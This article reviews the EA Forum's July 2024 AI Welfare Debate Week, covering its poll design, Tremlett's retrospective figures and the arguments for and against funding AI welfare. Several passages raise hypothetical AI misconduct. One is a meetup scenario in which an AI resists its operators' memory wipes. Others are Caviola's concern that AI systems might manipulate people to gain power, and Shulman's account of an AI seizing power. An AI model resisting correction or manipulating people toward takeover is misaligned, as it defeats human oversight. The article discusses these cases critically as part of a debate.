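# The EA Forum's AI Welfare Debate Week of July 2024 and its retrospective

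## What was AI Welfare Debate Week, and how did its poll work?

AI Welfare Debate Week was an event on the Effective Altruism Forum from 1 to 7 July 2024. Users debated the statement "AI welfare should be an EA priority" in posts and comments. More than 550 of them also voted on it by placing an icon on a line that ran from disagreement to agreement. Toby Tremlett of the Forum's staff ran the week, announced it on 18 June in *Announcing AI Welfare Debate Week (July 1-7)* (2024), and reviewed it that September in *AI Welfare Debate Week retrospective* (2024).

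Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to direct money and work to wherever they do the most good. Its members compare problems, asking for instance whether the next million dollars would do more good if spent on malaria, farmed animals or pandemic risk. They call these problems "causes" and the comparison "cause prioritisation". The Forum's debate weeks made some of this prioritisation public. In *Announcing Animal Welfare vs Global Health Debate Week (Oct 7-13)*, about the next such event, Tremlett (2024) called prioritisation a key principle of the movement and said the Forum's staff sometimes wondered where it happened.

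The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a non-profit, runs the Forum. Anyone with an account can publish posts, comments and short notes known as quick takes. Other users vote these up or down, which gives each one a score called karma.

AI welfare is the possible wellbeing of AI systems, including any pain, pleasure, frustration or satisfaction they might feel. Whether a computer system can feel anything is an open question. Writers on the subject use "digital minds" for minds that run on computer hardware and might have welfare, and "moral patients" for beings whose interests count for their own sake. A person can take the subject seriously without believing that any chatbot of 2024 suffered, if they think that later systems might suffer and that people may build a great many of them.

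### Choosing the statement

Tremlett first asked for suggestions on 30 May 2024 in *Toby Tremlett's Quick takes* (2023), a running page of notes he had started the previous December. He had nearly settled on digital minds as the topic. He wanted users to discuss whether digital minds should be an EA cause at all, how bad it would be to put too much or too little effort into them, and whether any promising work remained to be done. He wanted the debate statement to express a value judgement, not a forecast that one thing would happen before another, and to be clear enough that users would not spend the week arguing about words. He offered "Digital minds should be a top 5 EA cause area" as an example but called it "uncomfortably vague".

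Tremlett modelled the week on the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate* (2023), a collection of posts from that September on the costs and benefits of pausing or slowing some kinds of AI development. Ben West of CEA hosted that debate and invited a set of authors, most of whom posted one after another over about a week. Other users joined in with comments and posts of their own. According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2023), the participants could not agree on the basics of what they meant by "pause". Tremlett kept the mix of invited authors and open participation, and added an interactive banner to record users' opinions and how they changed.

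On 4 June, after conversations at the movement's EA Global conference, his new best guess for the poll statement was "the future will be worse if we create artificial sentience". Sentience here means the capacity to have good or bad feelings. This differed from the first draft because a voter could agree with it and still think that no EA money should go to the problem, perhaps because nobody could do anything about it. One user, Constance Li, liked the draft and proposed two others, one on whether digital minds will have sentience or moral status and one on whether people have a duty to develop protections for them.

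The statement Tremlett announced two weeks later was again about priorities, but it defined a priority by percentages instead of the rank used in the May draft. It read "AI welfare should be an EA priority" and had two footnotes. The first defined AI welfare as the "potential wellbeing" of "future artificial intelligence systems", and gave pain, pleasure, frustration and satisfaction as examples. The second defined "EA priority" to mean that 5% of talent and 5% of funding "should be allocated to this cause", counting only resources that were "unrestricted, i.e. open to EA-style cause prioritisation".

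Without its footnotes, the statement reads as a general claim that AI welfare matters. The second footnote made it a claim about a budget, so a voter who thought the cause deserved 3% had reason to disagree. Because the first footnote included the word "future", the vote, strictly read, did not cover the treatment of existing systems, though several posts during the week discussed them anyway.

On the third day, Tremlett defined "unrestricted" funding as all funding that donors allocate by roughly impartial reasoning about consequences. Grants from a foundation that supports only aid charities would not count, even if it happened to pick a charity that effective altruists favour. Before the event, he had told a commenter that he had in mind a chart of how EA funding divides among causes, and that the question was roughly whether AI welfare should make up 5% of it. Voters were thus judging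 what effective altruists should do on a scale set by their existing funding. He had no similar chart for talent.

Nathan Young, a Forum user, looked up such a breakdown during the week and reported in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2024) that 5% was in the same range as the movement's spending on animal welfare. That made 5% a demanding threshold for a subject few people worked on. Other users found further gaps in the definition, but Tremlett didn't fix them because hundreds of people had already voted.

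### Why Tremlett thought the topic urgent

In the announcement, Tremlett argued for holding the debate from the standpoint of someone who values the wellbeing of all beings impartially. If digital minds can matter about as much as humans do and are far easier to create, most of the moral patients who ever live may be digital. Even if they are a minority, there could be a vast number of them. He added that people might have "decades or less" to argue against creating digital minds, if that is the right course, and perhaps not much longer to argue for their proper treatment if they come to exist. He concluded that it was worth better understanding the likely paths, and what the EA community could do about them, as soon as possible.

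Much of this argument is conditional, and Tremlett asserted that the window was closing without defending the claim. The argument supports finding out more soon, but it doesn't support the specific figure of 5%, and Tremlett did not claim that it did. In *My current takes on AI Welfare* (2024), posted on the first morning, he said he weakly disagreed with the statement at the start of the week because he was too uncertain to tell whether work on AI welfare would do good or harm.

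He also listed some hopes for the discussion, which he asked readers not to take too seriously. He wanted users to discuss digital minds and AI welfare rather than AI in general. He hoped they would not spend too much of the week on whether AI will ever be sentient, although they would have to decide how to deal with the uncertainty. He expected to be more interested in the merits of AI welfare as a cause than in familiar arguments that one cause should dominate EA funding or that another should get nothing. That last hope was in tension with the second footnote. Because the budget was fixed, a voter who took the 5% seriously had to compare AI welfare with whatever would lose the money. Tremlett conceded that such comparisons were legitimate ways to reach a vote.

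### The funding background

In a comment on the announcement a week before the event, Siebe Rozendal passed on a report that Good Ventures had "supposedly" decided to stop funding artificial sentience. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, was by far the largest donor in effective altruism and made its grants through a partner organisation, Open Philanthropy.

The foundation's own statement, *An update from Good Ventures*, does not mention artificial sentience or digital minds. It announced that the foundation would leave a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking, and would by default take on no new causes in the near term. Good Ventures said it was doing this because work across so many areas had stretched its leaders too thin, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

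The link to digital minds comes from Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Open Philanthropy, who shared the statement on the Forum on 14 June in *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024). He gave research on the possible moral patienthood of digital minds as an example of a new area that his staff had wanted to explore but that Good Ventures did not plan to fund. On his account, the foundation had declined to enter the field, so "pull out" was too strong.

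Tremlett had named the topic two weeks before Berger's post, so the news did not prompt the debate, at least not publicly. It did make the vote matter more, because with the largest donor staying away, 5% of all unrestricted funding would have had to come from other donors or from a change of mind at Good Ventures. In October 2025 Berger reported that Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on digital minds. In July 2026 another grantmaker, Longview Philanthropy, closed its *Request for Proposals* on the subject.

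### How the poll worked

The poll was in a banner on the Forum's front page, which showed the statement above a line from disagree to agree, called the debate slider. Users voted by placing their icons anywhere along the line. They could hover over the footnotes to read the definitions.

Votes were public, with each icon linked to a named account, and users could withdraw their vote by clicking to remove their icon. The banner hid other people's votes until a user clicked "view results". Tremlett explained that this was for people who didn't want the general opinion to bias their own. Since users could choose to see the results before voting, the poll could not ensure that people made up their minds independently.

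During the week, users could move their icons as often as they liked. After a move, the site prompted them to say which debate week posts had influenced them. They chose from a drop-down list of every post with the event's tag, according to the EA Forum's *AI Welfare Debate Week* page. Besides debate-style posts, authors could contribute book reviews, links to work published elsewhere, or bullet points on cruxes, the beliefs on which a person's overall opinion depends.

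The drop-down list had no entry for comments, although a comment could change someone's vote. On the first day, under Tremlett's post about his own views, a user named Jonas Hallgren argued that advocates for AI welfare would need to convince only the main stakeholders, not the general public, and that expert opinion could spread from there. After some back and forth, Tremlett said he would move his vote to be a bit less sceptical.

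The Forum added a second slider inside posts, as a user named EdoArad had suggested. When readers changed their vote there, the site automatically credited the post they had open. This saved them from having to find the post in a list, but the post got credit even if something else had persuaded them.

The site used these answers to compile a list of the most influential posts, which it showed under the banner. Each cited post earned points according to how far the user had moved. Only a user's largest mind change counted for any one post, so users couldn't keep adding points to a post by moving their vote back and forth. Suppose a user moves from 0.30 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 1 (agree) and cites a post. The mind change is 0.25. If the user later moves back to 0.45 and cites the same post again, the second change is only 0.10, so it adds nothing.

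It is less clear how the site measured later moves. The announcement referred to how far users moved their icons, while Tremlett's retrospective described the score as the change from the initial vote. These are the same for a user's first move but can differ after that. Someone who moved across the line in small steps would score much higher if each move were measured from the initial vote.

The rule limits what the list can show in two ways. It counted how far readers moved their votes but not in which direction, so a post that moved readers towards disagreement could rank beside one that moved them towards agreement. It also counted only changes by people who had already voted, so a user who read five posts, changed their mind completely and then voted for the first time would not have been counted.

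The banner had no room for reasons, so on 2 July Tremlett opened the discussion thread for voters to explain their votes, say what would change their minds and offer to hold a written dialogue with someone who disagreed.

### The retrospective

Most of the published figures about the week come from the retrospective, which appeared on the Forum on 16 September 2024. Tremlett first wrote it for colleagues at CEA, then shared it more widely "in the spirit of more open communication". He described it as a review of the event "considered as a product" and said it did not summarise or assess the posts.

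In the retrospective, Tremlett checked the results against his targets for participation and mind changes, then looked at time spent on the site, new accounts and private messages, and went through the new features. When he called the week successful, he meant that people had used what the team built. He didn't judge whether AI welfare should be an EA priority or which side had argued better. He was also reviewing his own event. He wrote that he would ideally like to register such reviews in advance and fill in only the graphs and conclusions afterwards. He had not done so this time, so he may have settled on some of the questions after he knew how the week had gone.

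## Who took part, and how far did opinion move?

Tremlett set one numerical target for participation and another for mind changes, and the week easily exceeded both. He also had four less specific hopes, of which only the first, for good posts, was clearly fulfilled. The table compares his goals with the results he reported in the retrospective.

| Goal | Target | Result | Tremlett's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
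| Participation | 50 people voting, commenting or posting | 558 voters, 27 authors | Met |
| Mind changes | The equivalent of 25 people moving by 25% of the debate slider | 53 users made at least one move of 25% or more | Met |
| Good content | None | 28 posts, 7 of them with 50 karma or more | Successful |
| Engagement | None | 127 hours on debate posts, no clear rise overall | Seems unsuccessful |
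| New users | None | Very slightly more per day than in nearby weeks | Not noticeably successful |
| Private messages | None | No clear rise | Not noticeably successful |

### Participation and posts

The 558 voters alone were eleven times the participation target. Tremlett wrote that he got many more votes than he expected. The banner accounts for much of the margin, because placing an icon on it takes far less effort than writing a comment. One of his colleagues at CEA liked the low effort because it let users who never post or comment take part in public.

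The 27 authors wrote or co-wrote 28 posts. In a later tally, Tremlett counted 29 posts, 221 comments on them, and 559 votes. Seven posts reached 50 karma and the highest reached 77, which he did not consider very high. Six of the seven came from people he had spoken to or messaged beforehand, and the other was a critique of the debate's framing by a user named JWS.

Tremlett compared the debate week with Draft Amnesty Week, held that March, when the Forum encouraged users to publish unfinished drafts. That event drew posts from 42 authors, and 10 of the posts passed 50 karma. He argued that the debate week's posts were likely to be more valuable because they focused on one topic, but he found it hard to say how valuable they had turned out to be. He picked one for curation, which is how the staff feature a post, and considered a couple of others. He also asked readers of the retrospective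 whether any post had changed their mind or led to a collaboration, and the one reader who replied in the comments described a meetup instead.

### Time on the site

Users spent 127 hours on debate week posts during the week itself, or 11.6% of all the time they spent on the Forum. Over the fortnight from 1 to 14 July the figures were 181 hours and 7.5%. Tremlett did not give the totals in his text, but they follow from these numbers:

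- Debate week: 127 ÷ 0.116 ≈ 1,095 hours
- The fortnight: 181 ÷ 0.075 ≈ 2,413 hours
- The week after the debate: 2,413 − 1,095 ≈ 1,320 hours

The Forum was thus about a fifth busier in the week after the event than during it, and rounding in the percentages is too small to reverse that. Tremlett likewise remarked that average daily engagement was higher in the following week. His later tally for the three weeks from 1 July is about 3,860 hours, which leaves roughly 1,450 for the third week, so traffic kept rising as interest in the debate posts faded. However, the busiest single day between 1 July and 21 August was in debate week, on 3 July, when Tremlett mentioned the event in the Forum's email digest.

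Excluding the debate posts, users spent about 970 hours on the Forum during debate week and about 1,265 hours the week after. The debate may have drawn readers away from other posts, or the first week of July may have been quiet anyway because of the American holiday, and these figures can't show which.

Many people voted without reading much. Even if voters accounted for all 127 hours of reading, they averaged less than 14 minutes each across 28 posts.

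June is a poor baseline because of an unrelated row over Manifest, a festival in Berkeley nominally about prediction markets. An attendee complained in *my experience at the controversial manifest 2024* that some of its speakers had attracted a crowd interested in eugenics. The organisers acknowledged in *why so many racists at manifest* (2024) that they had invited "a handful of controversial speakers". Tremlett noted that the row had raised engagement before the debate week, and listed 244 comments for 17 June and 349 for 18 June, the day he announced the event. The comparison with the weeks after the debate doesn't have this problem, and it shows no lasting gain either.

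New accounts also peaked on 3 July. Debate week had the highest daily average of any week between 24 June and 22 August, but by a very small margin. Users started fewer private conversations per day during debate week than in the following two weeks, and some of debate week's were Tremlett's own, with authors. The average number of messages per user was slightly higher. Tremlett concluded that debate week did not stand out.

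### How far votes moved

Tremlett aimed for the "equivalent" of 25 people changing their minds by a quarter of the slider. Read literally, that is a total movement of 6.25 slider lengths (25 × 0.25), which 50 people could also have reached by moving an eighth each. He instead reported the number of users who made at least one move of a quarter of the slider or more, which was 53. The difference doesn't affect his verdict, because 53 is more than twice 25, and those users' moves total at least 13.25 slider lengths, more than twice 6.25.

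Those 53 users were about 9.5% of the 558 voters. The rest either moved their vote by less than a quarter of the slider at a time or never changed it. Tremlett did not say how many were in each group, but he did say there were many more first votes than changes.

The count of 53 also doesn't show which way users moved. If 50 had moved towards agreement and 3 towards disagreement, the week would have been a success for advocates of AI welfare, but if 27 had moved one way and 26 the other, opinion as a whole might not have changed. A user who moved a quarter of the way across and later moved back would still be counted.

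Tremlett also did not publish an average vote for the start or end of the week. He showed the final distribution in a histogram lined up with the slider. He called the histogram "hacky" and described the votes as "quite nicely distributed". A second chart plotted votes by the hour and used colour to show the size of each change, but again not its direction. His later tally of debate weeks gives the number of votes but no average. The votes were public, so a reader could have estimated an average from the banner while it was up, although users complained that so many icons made the distribution hard to see.

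Even if all 53 users had moved towards agreement, the average might have changed very little. If each had moved exactly 0.25 and nobody else had moved, the average of the 558 votes would have risen by 13.25 ÷ 558, or about 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger moves would have raised it further, and smaller moves by other users could have added to the shift or cancelled it. The published figures show that a minority of voters moved a long way, but not whether the Forum ended the week more favourable to AI welfare than it began.

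The timing of the votes is another reason for caution. By the early afternoon of 3 July, 340 users had voted, about 61% of the eventual total, with more than four days still to go. Most voters therefore gave their first answer before they could read anything published later in the week. If reading changed someone's mind before they first voted, the poll did not record that change.

Voting was also self-selected. Those who took part had visited the site that week and cared enough about an unusual topic to place an icon, so they were not a random sample of the Forum's users, let alone of the effective altruism movement. They voted under their account names, which may have made some reluctant to take a position that colleagues or funders would dislike. Tremlett offered no evidence on how strong either effect was.

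### Why the most influential posts list failed

Tremlett had hoped the list of most influential posts would show which writing from the week was most informative, but he concluded that it "didn't work out as planned". Only 30 users cited posts when they changed their minds, and his own announcement, which he thought should not have ranked, came second.

Thirty users is very few for ranking 28 posts. It also means that at least 23 of the 53 people who made large moves cited nothing. A comment or a conversation elsewhere might have persuaded them, or they may have ignored the prompt.

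The scoring made the shortage of data worse because points depended on how far a user moved. Suppose one user cites post A after moving 0.90, almost the full length of the slider, and four users cite post B after moving 0.20 each. Post A gets 0.90 points and ranks above post B, which gets 0.80. Tremlett noted that giving every mind change the same number of points would have produced "a more rational leaderboard" that week. Under that rule, post B would win by four points to one.

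Tremlett did not explain why the announcement scored so well. The slider inside posts may have contributed. Someone who opened the announcement to check what "EA priority" meant, and then changed their vote there, would have given it points without being persuaded of anything about AI welfare. This is a guess, because he had no statistics on how often people used that slider.

### What did a vote mean?

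Some of the movement may reflect people working out what the question meant. A user who voted before reading the footnotes had good reason to move left afterwards, even if their view of AI welfare had not changed. Several users argued during the week that the question was unclear even with the footnotes.

One of them, Jason, asked how much of the movement's money and talent was "unrestricted". If a tenth of it was, 5% of that tenth would be only 0.5% of the whole, and the debate would be about whether AI welfare deserved to be a minor cause. If nine-tenths was, the figure would be 4.5%, a much larger commitment. Jason said the answer would affect where he put his icon. Tremlett's definition of "unrestricted" made clear which kind of funding he meant, but not how much of it there was.

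A user named finm commented on the announcement that the statement gave no timescale. If the 5% applied to the next year or so, finm estimated, effective altruists would have to find ways to spend about $10 million on AI welfare by the end of 2025. A voter might think this very hard to do and still believe that extra work on AI welfare would be highly valuable. According to finm, people could have said similar things about pandemic prevention or AI governance in their early days. A "disagree" vote could therefore express doubt about how fast a young field can grow, but other users would read it as doubt about the cause.

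On 3 July, in his running page of notes, Tremlett called this "a very fair point" and admitted that he had overlooked the timescale. He said that if he wrote the statement again, he might specify the next decade or the next year. The choice matters because someone could reject 5% for 2025 but accept it as an average over ten years, with spending that starts low and rises as the field trains more people.

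On the same day NickLaing, in *NickLaing's Quick takes* (2023), objected to the 5% threshold. He argued that it allows at most 20 priorities, and more realistically 5 to 15, since some causes will take 10% to 30% each. He would have set it at 1% or 2%, which by his reckoning would still come to $10 million a year on conservative assumptions. He pointed out that 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, had AI welfare among its top 16 causes but not its top 8. That sounded to him like a priority, though one that would probably fall short of 5%. He added that the answer depends on how finely one divides causes, since global health could count as one cause, or mosquito nets, deworming and cash transfers could count as three.

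Jason replied that people don't ordinarily call something a priority if it gets 1% of resources. A 1% bar would allow up to 100 priorities, or perhaps 10 to 40 in practice, which would make the word much weaker. NickLaing raised his own bar to 2%. Tremlett thought the objection was a good one. He suggested that "Top EA Priority" might have been more accurate, or that he could have asked whether AI welfare should be "more of" a priority, with strong agreement meaning that funding and talent should triple.

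Users' estimates of how much money 5% represented varied, so two people who agreed on how many dollars AI welfare should receive could still vote on opposite sides. For finm, 5% was about $10 million. NickLaing estimated that 1% or 2% would come to that amount, which would make 5% $25 million to $50 million a year. JWS put 5% at about $49 million.

The hardest case was a voter who supported AI welfare, but at less than the 5% threshold. On 4 July a user, Leo, told Tremlett that someone who strongly favoured 3% and strongly opposed 5% should put their icon at the far left, where they would look like an opponent of the whole cause. Leo would have preferred to ask what percentage AI welfare should get, with a slider from 0% to 100%. Tremlett replied that he would treat "a half agree" as some percentage under 5%, and suggested that voters explain themselves in the discussion thread. Leo objected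 that other people could take a half agree to mean either about 2.5% of resources or 5% with some reservations.

Leo read the slider as measuring agreement with one exact claim. Tremlett read it partly as a scale of how much to spend, at least below 5%. It could not work that way above 5%, because a voter who wanted 5% and one who wanted 20% would both belong at the far right. Since voters could choose either reading, nobody can convert an average position into a preferred budget.

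This happened in the comments on Tremlett's discussion thread. One user wavered between "moderately disagree", neutral and slight agreement before leaning towards the first, yet could not imagine giving AI welfare less than 2% of the movement's resources. Two percent would have been a large commitment to a small field. Another contributor thought AI welfare work was probably very important but had no opinion on exactly how much of it there should be, which was the question in the footnote.

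Tremlett left the wording alone out of fairness to the 340 users who had already voted. A new definition halfway through would also have mixed answers to two different questions on the same line. Voters continued to interpret the wording differently, and only those who wrote in the thread made their interpretation clear.

### Effects outside the Forum

In the retrospective, Tremlett listed a few effects beyond the site. An unnamed organisation aligned with effective altruism asked for the vote data to inform its fundraising and perhaps to find collaborators. The votes were attached to account names, so the data could help it identify possible supporters among those who voted near "agree". The Forum team gave it only what was already public, in a more readable form. Tremlett also credited the week with influencing Metaculus, a forecasting site, to run its own "focus week".

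The best-documented effect is a rationality meetup of about half a dozen people in Waterloo, Ontario. Its organiser, a user named jenn, wrote that the debate week had directly prompted it. In the invitation, *radical empathy and ai welfare*, jenn expressed disappointment that most of the week's posts had not engaged with radical empathy, the idea in effective altruism that concern should extend to beings very unlike oneself. Two of the three main readings were from 2019, and the invitation linked to Tremlett's announcement for more technical material.

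The group discussed an invented medical research system called AIssistant, whose operators periodically wipe its memory. It begins to ask for longer gaps between wipes and for alternatives to them, while its research is still likely to save many lives. The question in the invitation was whether the researchers should grant these requests when they could not agree on whether the system was sentient. According to jenn, basically everyone found the behaviour suspicious and wanted to destroy the machine immediately. They then tried and failed to think of a way for an AI system to signal that it deserved moral consideration without also signalling that it was dangerous. jenn did not claim that any of this was new, but came away with a greater appreciation of how complex the question was.

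## What were the main arguments for and against?

Most posts during the week were about whether AI welfare matters, and few addressed the 5% threshold. JWS, who posted a critique on the last evening, had read or skimmed the other posts and found no specific reference to the debate statement. Users argued mainly about the statement's premises, starting with how many minds might be at stake.

### How much could be at stake

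In *Digital Minds*, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin (2024) gave the fullest version of the argument from scale. They used the term "digital minds" only for conscious systems. Anyone who can run one such mind can copy the software, so the population could grow exponentially until hardware runs short. Circuits are also much faster than neurons, so a single digital mind might fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours. Digital suffering could then quickly exceed all the suffering people and animals have ever experienced.

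Each step could fail. Digital minds are impossible under some theories of consciousness, and the designs that produce consciousness might have no commercial use. The three philosophers still thought the possibility too plausible to dismiss. They cited David Chalmers, who suggested in 2023 that there was roughly a 5–10% chance that the language models of the time were conscious, and at least a 25% chance that digital minds would exist within a decade.

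In Tremlett's discussion thread, a user named trammell argued that failing to create happy artificial minds would probably be a greater loss than the harm from creating suffering ones. People might build a future that is very comfortable for themselves and never create the happy minds that could have existed alongside them. For a utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible, that would waste most of the future's potential value. Trammell expected the harm from suffering machines to be smaller because it would be accidental, whereas people who wanted happy minds could design them to be happy.

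This argument depends on the premise that a world is worse if happy beings who could have existed are never created. Many people reject that premise, so for them only the risk of suffering remains as a reason for concern. Trammell thought that risk also justified a lot of effort.

### Could the work wait?

The best-known argument against acting now accepts that digital minds matter enormously. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI strategy and governance, posted this deferral argument early in the week, in five steps:

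1. If humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI and sends out von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves, it will be able to run far more than 10^80 computer operations. Put to good use, these could be worth far more than 10^60 happy human lives.
2. AI suffering in the short term will involve fewer than 10^40 operations, and nobody will be trying to maximise it. It matters far less than 10^20 happy human lives, and very likely less than 10^10.
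3. Next to 10^60, even 10^20 is negligible.
4. Early habits in the treatment of AI systems are very unlikely to become locked in. The things that might cause suffering soon, such as training language models, are very different from the things that might cause it on a cosmic scale. There will also be plenty of time for research before anyone sets the probes' goals.
5. People should therefore not trade humanity's survival for short-term AI welfare, and ordinary AI safety work is the best way to help digital minds in the long term.

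The two numbers differ by a factor of 10^40, so raising the chance of the good long-term future by one part in 10^40 would be worth as much as preventing all the short-term suffering. But AI welfare research today would be worth just as much if it made the long-term future better by one part in 10^40. Trammell made a similar point to Stein-Perlman in the discussion thread, saying that the size of the future usually multiplies the value of both kinds of work equally, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The argument therefore depends on step 4, which Stein-Perlman later marked as the questionable one.

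One user challenged that step with a scenario in which aligned AI, meaning AI that does what its controllers intend, gives a small group lasting control over the world. The group plans the future without considering AI welfare, and many AI systems suffer as a result. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was possible and that much of the value of AI welfare work came from such cases. But he thought it unlikely, because the group would have to be in a great rush or choose badly despite superintelligent advisers. Others found both conditions quite plausible. Rival powers racing to claim space might launch probes as soon as they could build them, and arrogant leaders might tell their AI systems to carry out a plan without asking them whether it was a good one.

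Derek Shiller, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, doubted that the advisers would solve the problem even if people consulted them. He expected advanced AI to be good at drawing conclusions from people's assumptions but not much help in choosing those assumptions. He also thought that within a few decades digital minds might be so much a part of social life that their place in it would be extremely hard to change.

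Shiller's own post for the week gave an example, using the philosopher Shelly Kagan's thought experiment about a civilisation of robots that have families, plans and art but no feelings. A scientist from Earth is about to dissect a young robot when its mother runs up and begs him to stop. Shiller thought people would decide by gut feeling whether such beings matter, so if society chose wrongly, later arguments would be unlikely to correct the mistake. Society might fill the future with minds whose lives have no value, or mistreat minds that do matter. He said he didn't know the right answer, and his own team was divided. His argument is a reason to think about the question early, but it doesn't show which view to promote.

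*Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (Saad, 2024) argued that the next decade might be a critical window because governments had made few decisions about how to treat digital minds, a small number of companies were choosing their designs, and the subject was not yet partisan. Saad defined a digital minds takeoff as the period in which digital minds go from having no capacity for welfare to collectively having a great deal of it. He noted that the human population grows by about 1% a year, while the number of digital minds could conceivably double in days. Even a "slow" takeoff of 10% a year, which doubles the total in a little over seven years, could happen faster than people become willing to extend moral concern.

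Stein-Perlman replied that Saad was measuring the wrong thing. One of Saad's benchmarks was a welfare capacity equal to that of 100 billion humans within 50 years, which is negligible compared with 10^60. Saad answered that a takeoff could affect the long term through its effect on alignment. If AI systems deserve moral consideration before anyone knows how to align them, developers may have to choose between treating them well and making them safe. Scrupulous companies would face what he called an "ethical treatment tax" and might lose the race to less scrupulous ones. A company that ignored the problem might train its systems to hold values biased against digital minds. He concluded that digital minds, if they are created at all, should come after alignment is solved.

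A user who had pressed him on the point said this was the right type of argument for AI welfare as a long-term cause, and that the week had lacked it. The argument answers Stein-Perlman on his own terms. But it mainly supports delaying the creation of digital minds, and much of the research done during the week had other aims.

In the discussion thread, one voter argued that society could fix most mistakes about AI welfare later but could not reverse extinction. Another replied that it might take three years to set up training for experts and three more to train them, so they would not be ready in time if the field started only when the public debate did. The first voter responded that they saw no reason to expect only one such debate.

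### Would AI welfare conflict with AI safety?

In a post published on the first morning, Lucius Caviola argued that pursuing either aim could undermine the other. He thought AI systems might gain not only basic protection from suffering but also the right to own their labour, copy themselves or vote. Since software is easy to copy, they could soon outnumber human voters. If they kept what they earned, human incomes could fall sharply. Some might manipulate people into granting them rights as part of a plan to take power.

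Measures to control AI could harm any systems that have interests. Caviola compared holding a system that wants autonomy to keeping someone enslaved. Developers might try to avoid this by building systems that are happy to serve, but he doubted that they would build only those. Models trained on human writing might pick up a human desire for freedom, and customers might want companions with authentic human feelings. Some philosophers also think it is wrong to create a willing servant, even a happy one.

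He thought slowing AI development could serve both causes, because it would give safety researchers more time to work on alignment and everyone else more time to study consciousness and write laws. But he warned that a slowdown could leave the United States behind China or another authoritarian country.

A commenter quoted an answer to the first of these conflicts from Carl Shulman, a researcher interviewed on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Shulman pointed out that an AI system that seized power could create other AI systems for its own purposes. If mining robots worked better when they suffered for every speck of dust they missed, it might build them that way, much as humans built factory farms. So people who care about AI welfare have their own reason to prevent a takeover. Caviola's conflict remains, because some safety measures might still harm the systems they control, but giving up on safety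 for the sake of AI systems could leave most of them worse off.

Stein-Perlman agreed that people should work out how to use language models without accidentally torturing them, because he thought tortured systems would be more likely to do something catastrophic.

### Did anyone justify 5%?

JWS tried to work out what a vote for the statement would mean in practice. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, listed 8,983 lifetime members, and JWS used them as a rough count of effective altruists. An estimate of the movement's funding for 2023 supplied the money:

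- People: 5% of 8,983 ≈ 449
- Money: 5% of $980.8 million ≈ $49 million a year

JWS assumed that the people and money would have to come from other causes, such as animal welfare, and wondered whether those who voted "agree" had realised this. Animal welfare received about $54 million by the same estimate.

A commenter who had worked on surveys of the movement argued that the headcount was much too high, because many pledgers are retired, or give money and work elsewhere. Survey results suggested that about 1,300 people worked in effective altruist organisations, 5% of whom would be about 67. Counting everyone who reported doing direct work raised the figure to around 114, which still included people in operations. This correction cuts the number of staff needed by about three-quarters or more but leaves the $49 million unchanged, or $430,000 to $730,000 per person.

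JWS had also read the statement as a demand for immediate change. A commenter thought the change could be gradual, starting with $5 million to $10 million in the first year and about 45 people by the middle of the second, and expanding only while good opportunities remained. JWS accepted that this was possible.

JWS's more general complaint was that authors had argued from what might be true. They wrote that AI systems might soon be conscious or that most future minds might be digital, and JWS replied each time that they might not. Such a precautionary argument could justify acting on almost any hypothetical danger. Some authors whose model JWS had criticised answered that someone should find out whether AI systems were sentient precisely because nobody knew and a mistake could be terrible. That is a good reason to pay for research, but not much of a basis for deciding how much to spend.

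Shiller defended acting early by analogy with farming. He wished that campaigners had lobbied against intensive animal agriculture in the 1930s, before farmers came to depend on it. Another user added that people design AI systems, which should make it easier to influence their welfare from the start. Trammell pointed to India, where Hinduism had long discouraged eating meat and factory farming was less widespread. JWS was unconvinced and compared the claim that this was a unique early opportunity to warnings in 2008 that the CERN particle collider might create a black hole.

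The farming analogy benefits from hindsight, because people now know that the industry grew and that the animals can suffer. Neither is certain for AI systems. Still, Shiller and JWS disagreed less about money than their exchange suggests. Shiller said the field lacked the trained people and the clear strategy needed to use $50 million a year well, and that spending so much soon could make things worse. JWS was happy for the movement to fund a few specialists.

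Another critic noted that nobody on either side had tried to estimate, even roughly, how much suffering a dollar spent on helping AI systems in the near future would prevent. Supporters of such work could have made that estimate and compared it with work on factory farming.

Kyle Fish, who was working with the philosopher Robert Long on research and on contacts with AI companies, proposed that AI welfare grow to about 5% of the resources going into AI safety. He would have wanted better models of its value before going beyond that, and he still ranked alignment well above it for the long term. His reasons for expanding AI welfare work included how few people worked in the field, a backlog of feasible projects, and a wish to be someone who cares early about a new kind of being.

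Fish's 5% is a share of AI safety funding, while the debate statement's 5% is a share of the whole movement's funding. JWS's total of $980.8 million does not show how much went to AI safety. If AI safety received a fifth of it, Fish's share would be about $9.8 million, and if it received a tenth, about $4.9 million. The debate statement would require about $49 million. Fish may also have meant to include safety funding from outside the movement, which would raise his figure.

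### Could anyone know what helps an AI system?

A user named LGS thought the question of budgets was irrelevant because nobody can do anything useful for language models. The models may well be conscious, LGS argued, but what they write reveals only the character they are playing. LGS imagined training one model on the writing of sad people and another on a cheerful author's stories about sadness. Both might produce the same sad paragraph, and a reader could not tell from it whether either model was suffering, just as an actor's lines do not show how the actor feels.

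Commenters looked for other evidence. One suggested that research on animal brains might show what suffering looks like from the inside, and so what to look for in an artificial network. LGS withdrew the claim that this was impossible in principle, but thought it might take a hundred years. Another commenter argued that the character itself might matter, because a model trained to see itself as an honest, harmless assistant might register that it had acted against that identity, and the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's account of pain would seem to count this as suffering. LGS asked whether fictional characters could suffer too, and one user accepted that they could in principle, if a writer's mind simulated them in enough detail.

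LGS's argument is strong against relying on what a chatbot says about how it feels, but weaker against methods that examine how a system works, which Mogensen and colleagues favoured. They conceded that the science of consciousness was further along than the science of pleasure and pain. Researchers might one day establish that a system is conscious and still not know whether its experience is good or bad.

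Tremlett began the week with related doubts. He could believe in animal consciousness because animals share an evolutionary history with humans and respond similarly to things like anaesthetics. AI developers, by contrast, have incentives to make systems behave in ways people like, so the same behaviour in an AI might have a quite different cause. He also feared that a successful campaign for AI welfare could lead people to fill the future with machines that said they were happy but felt nothing.

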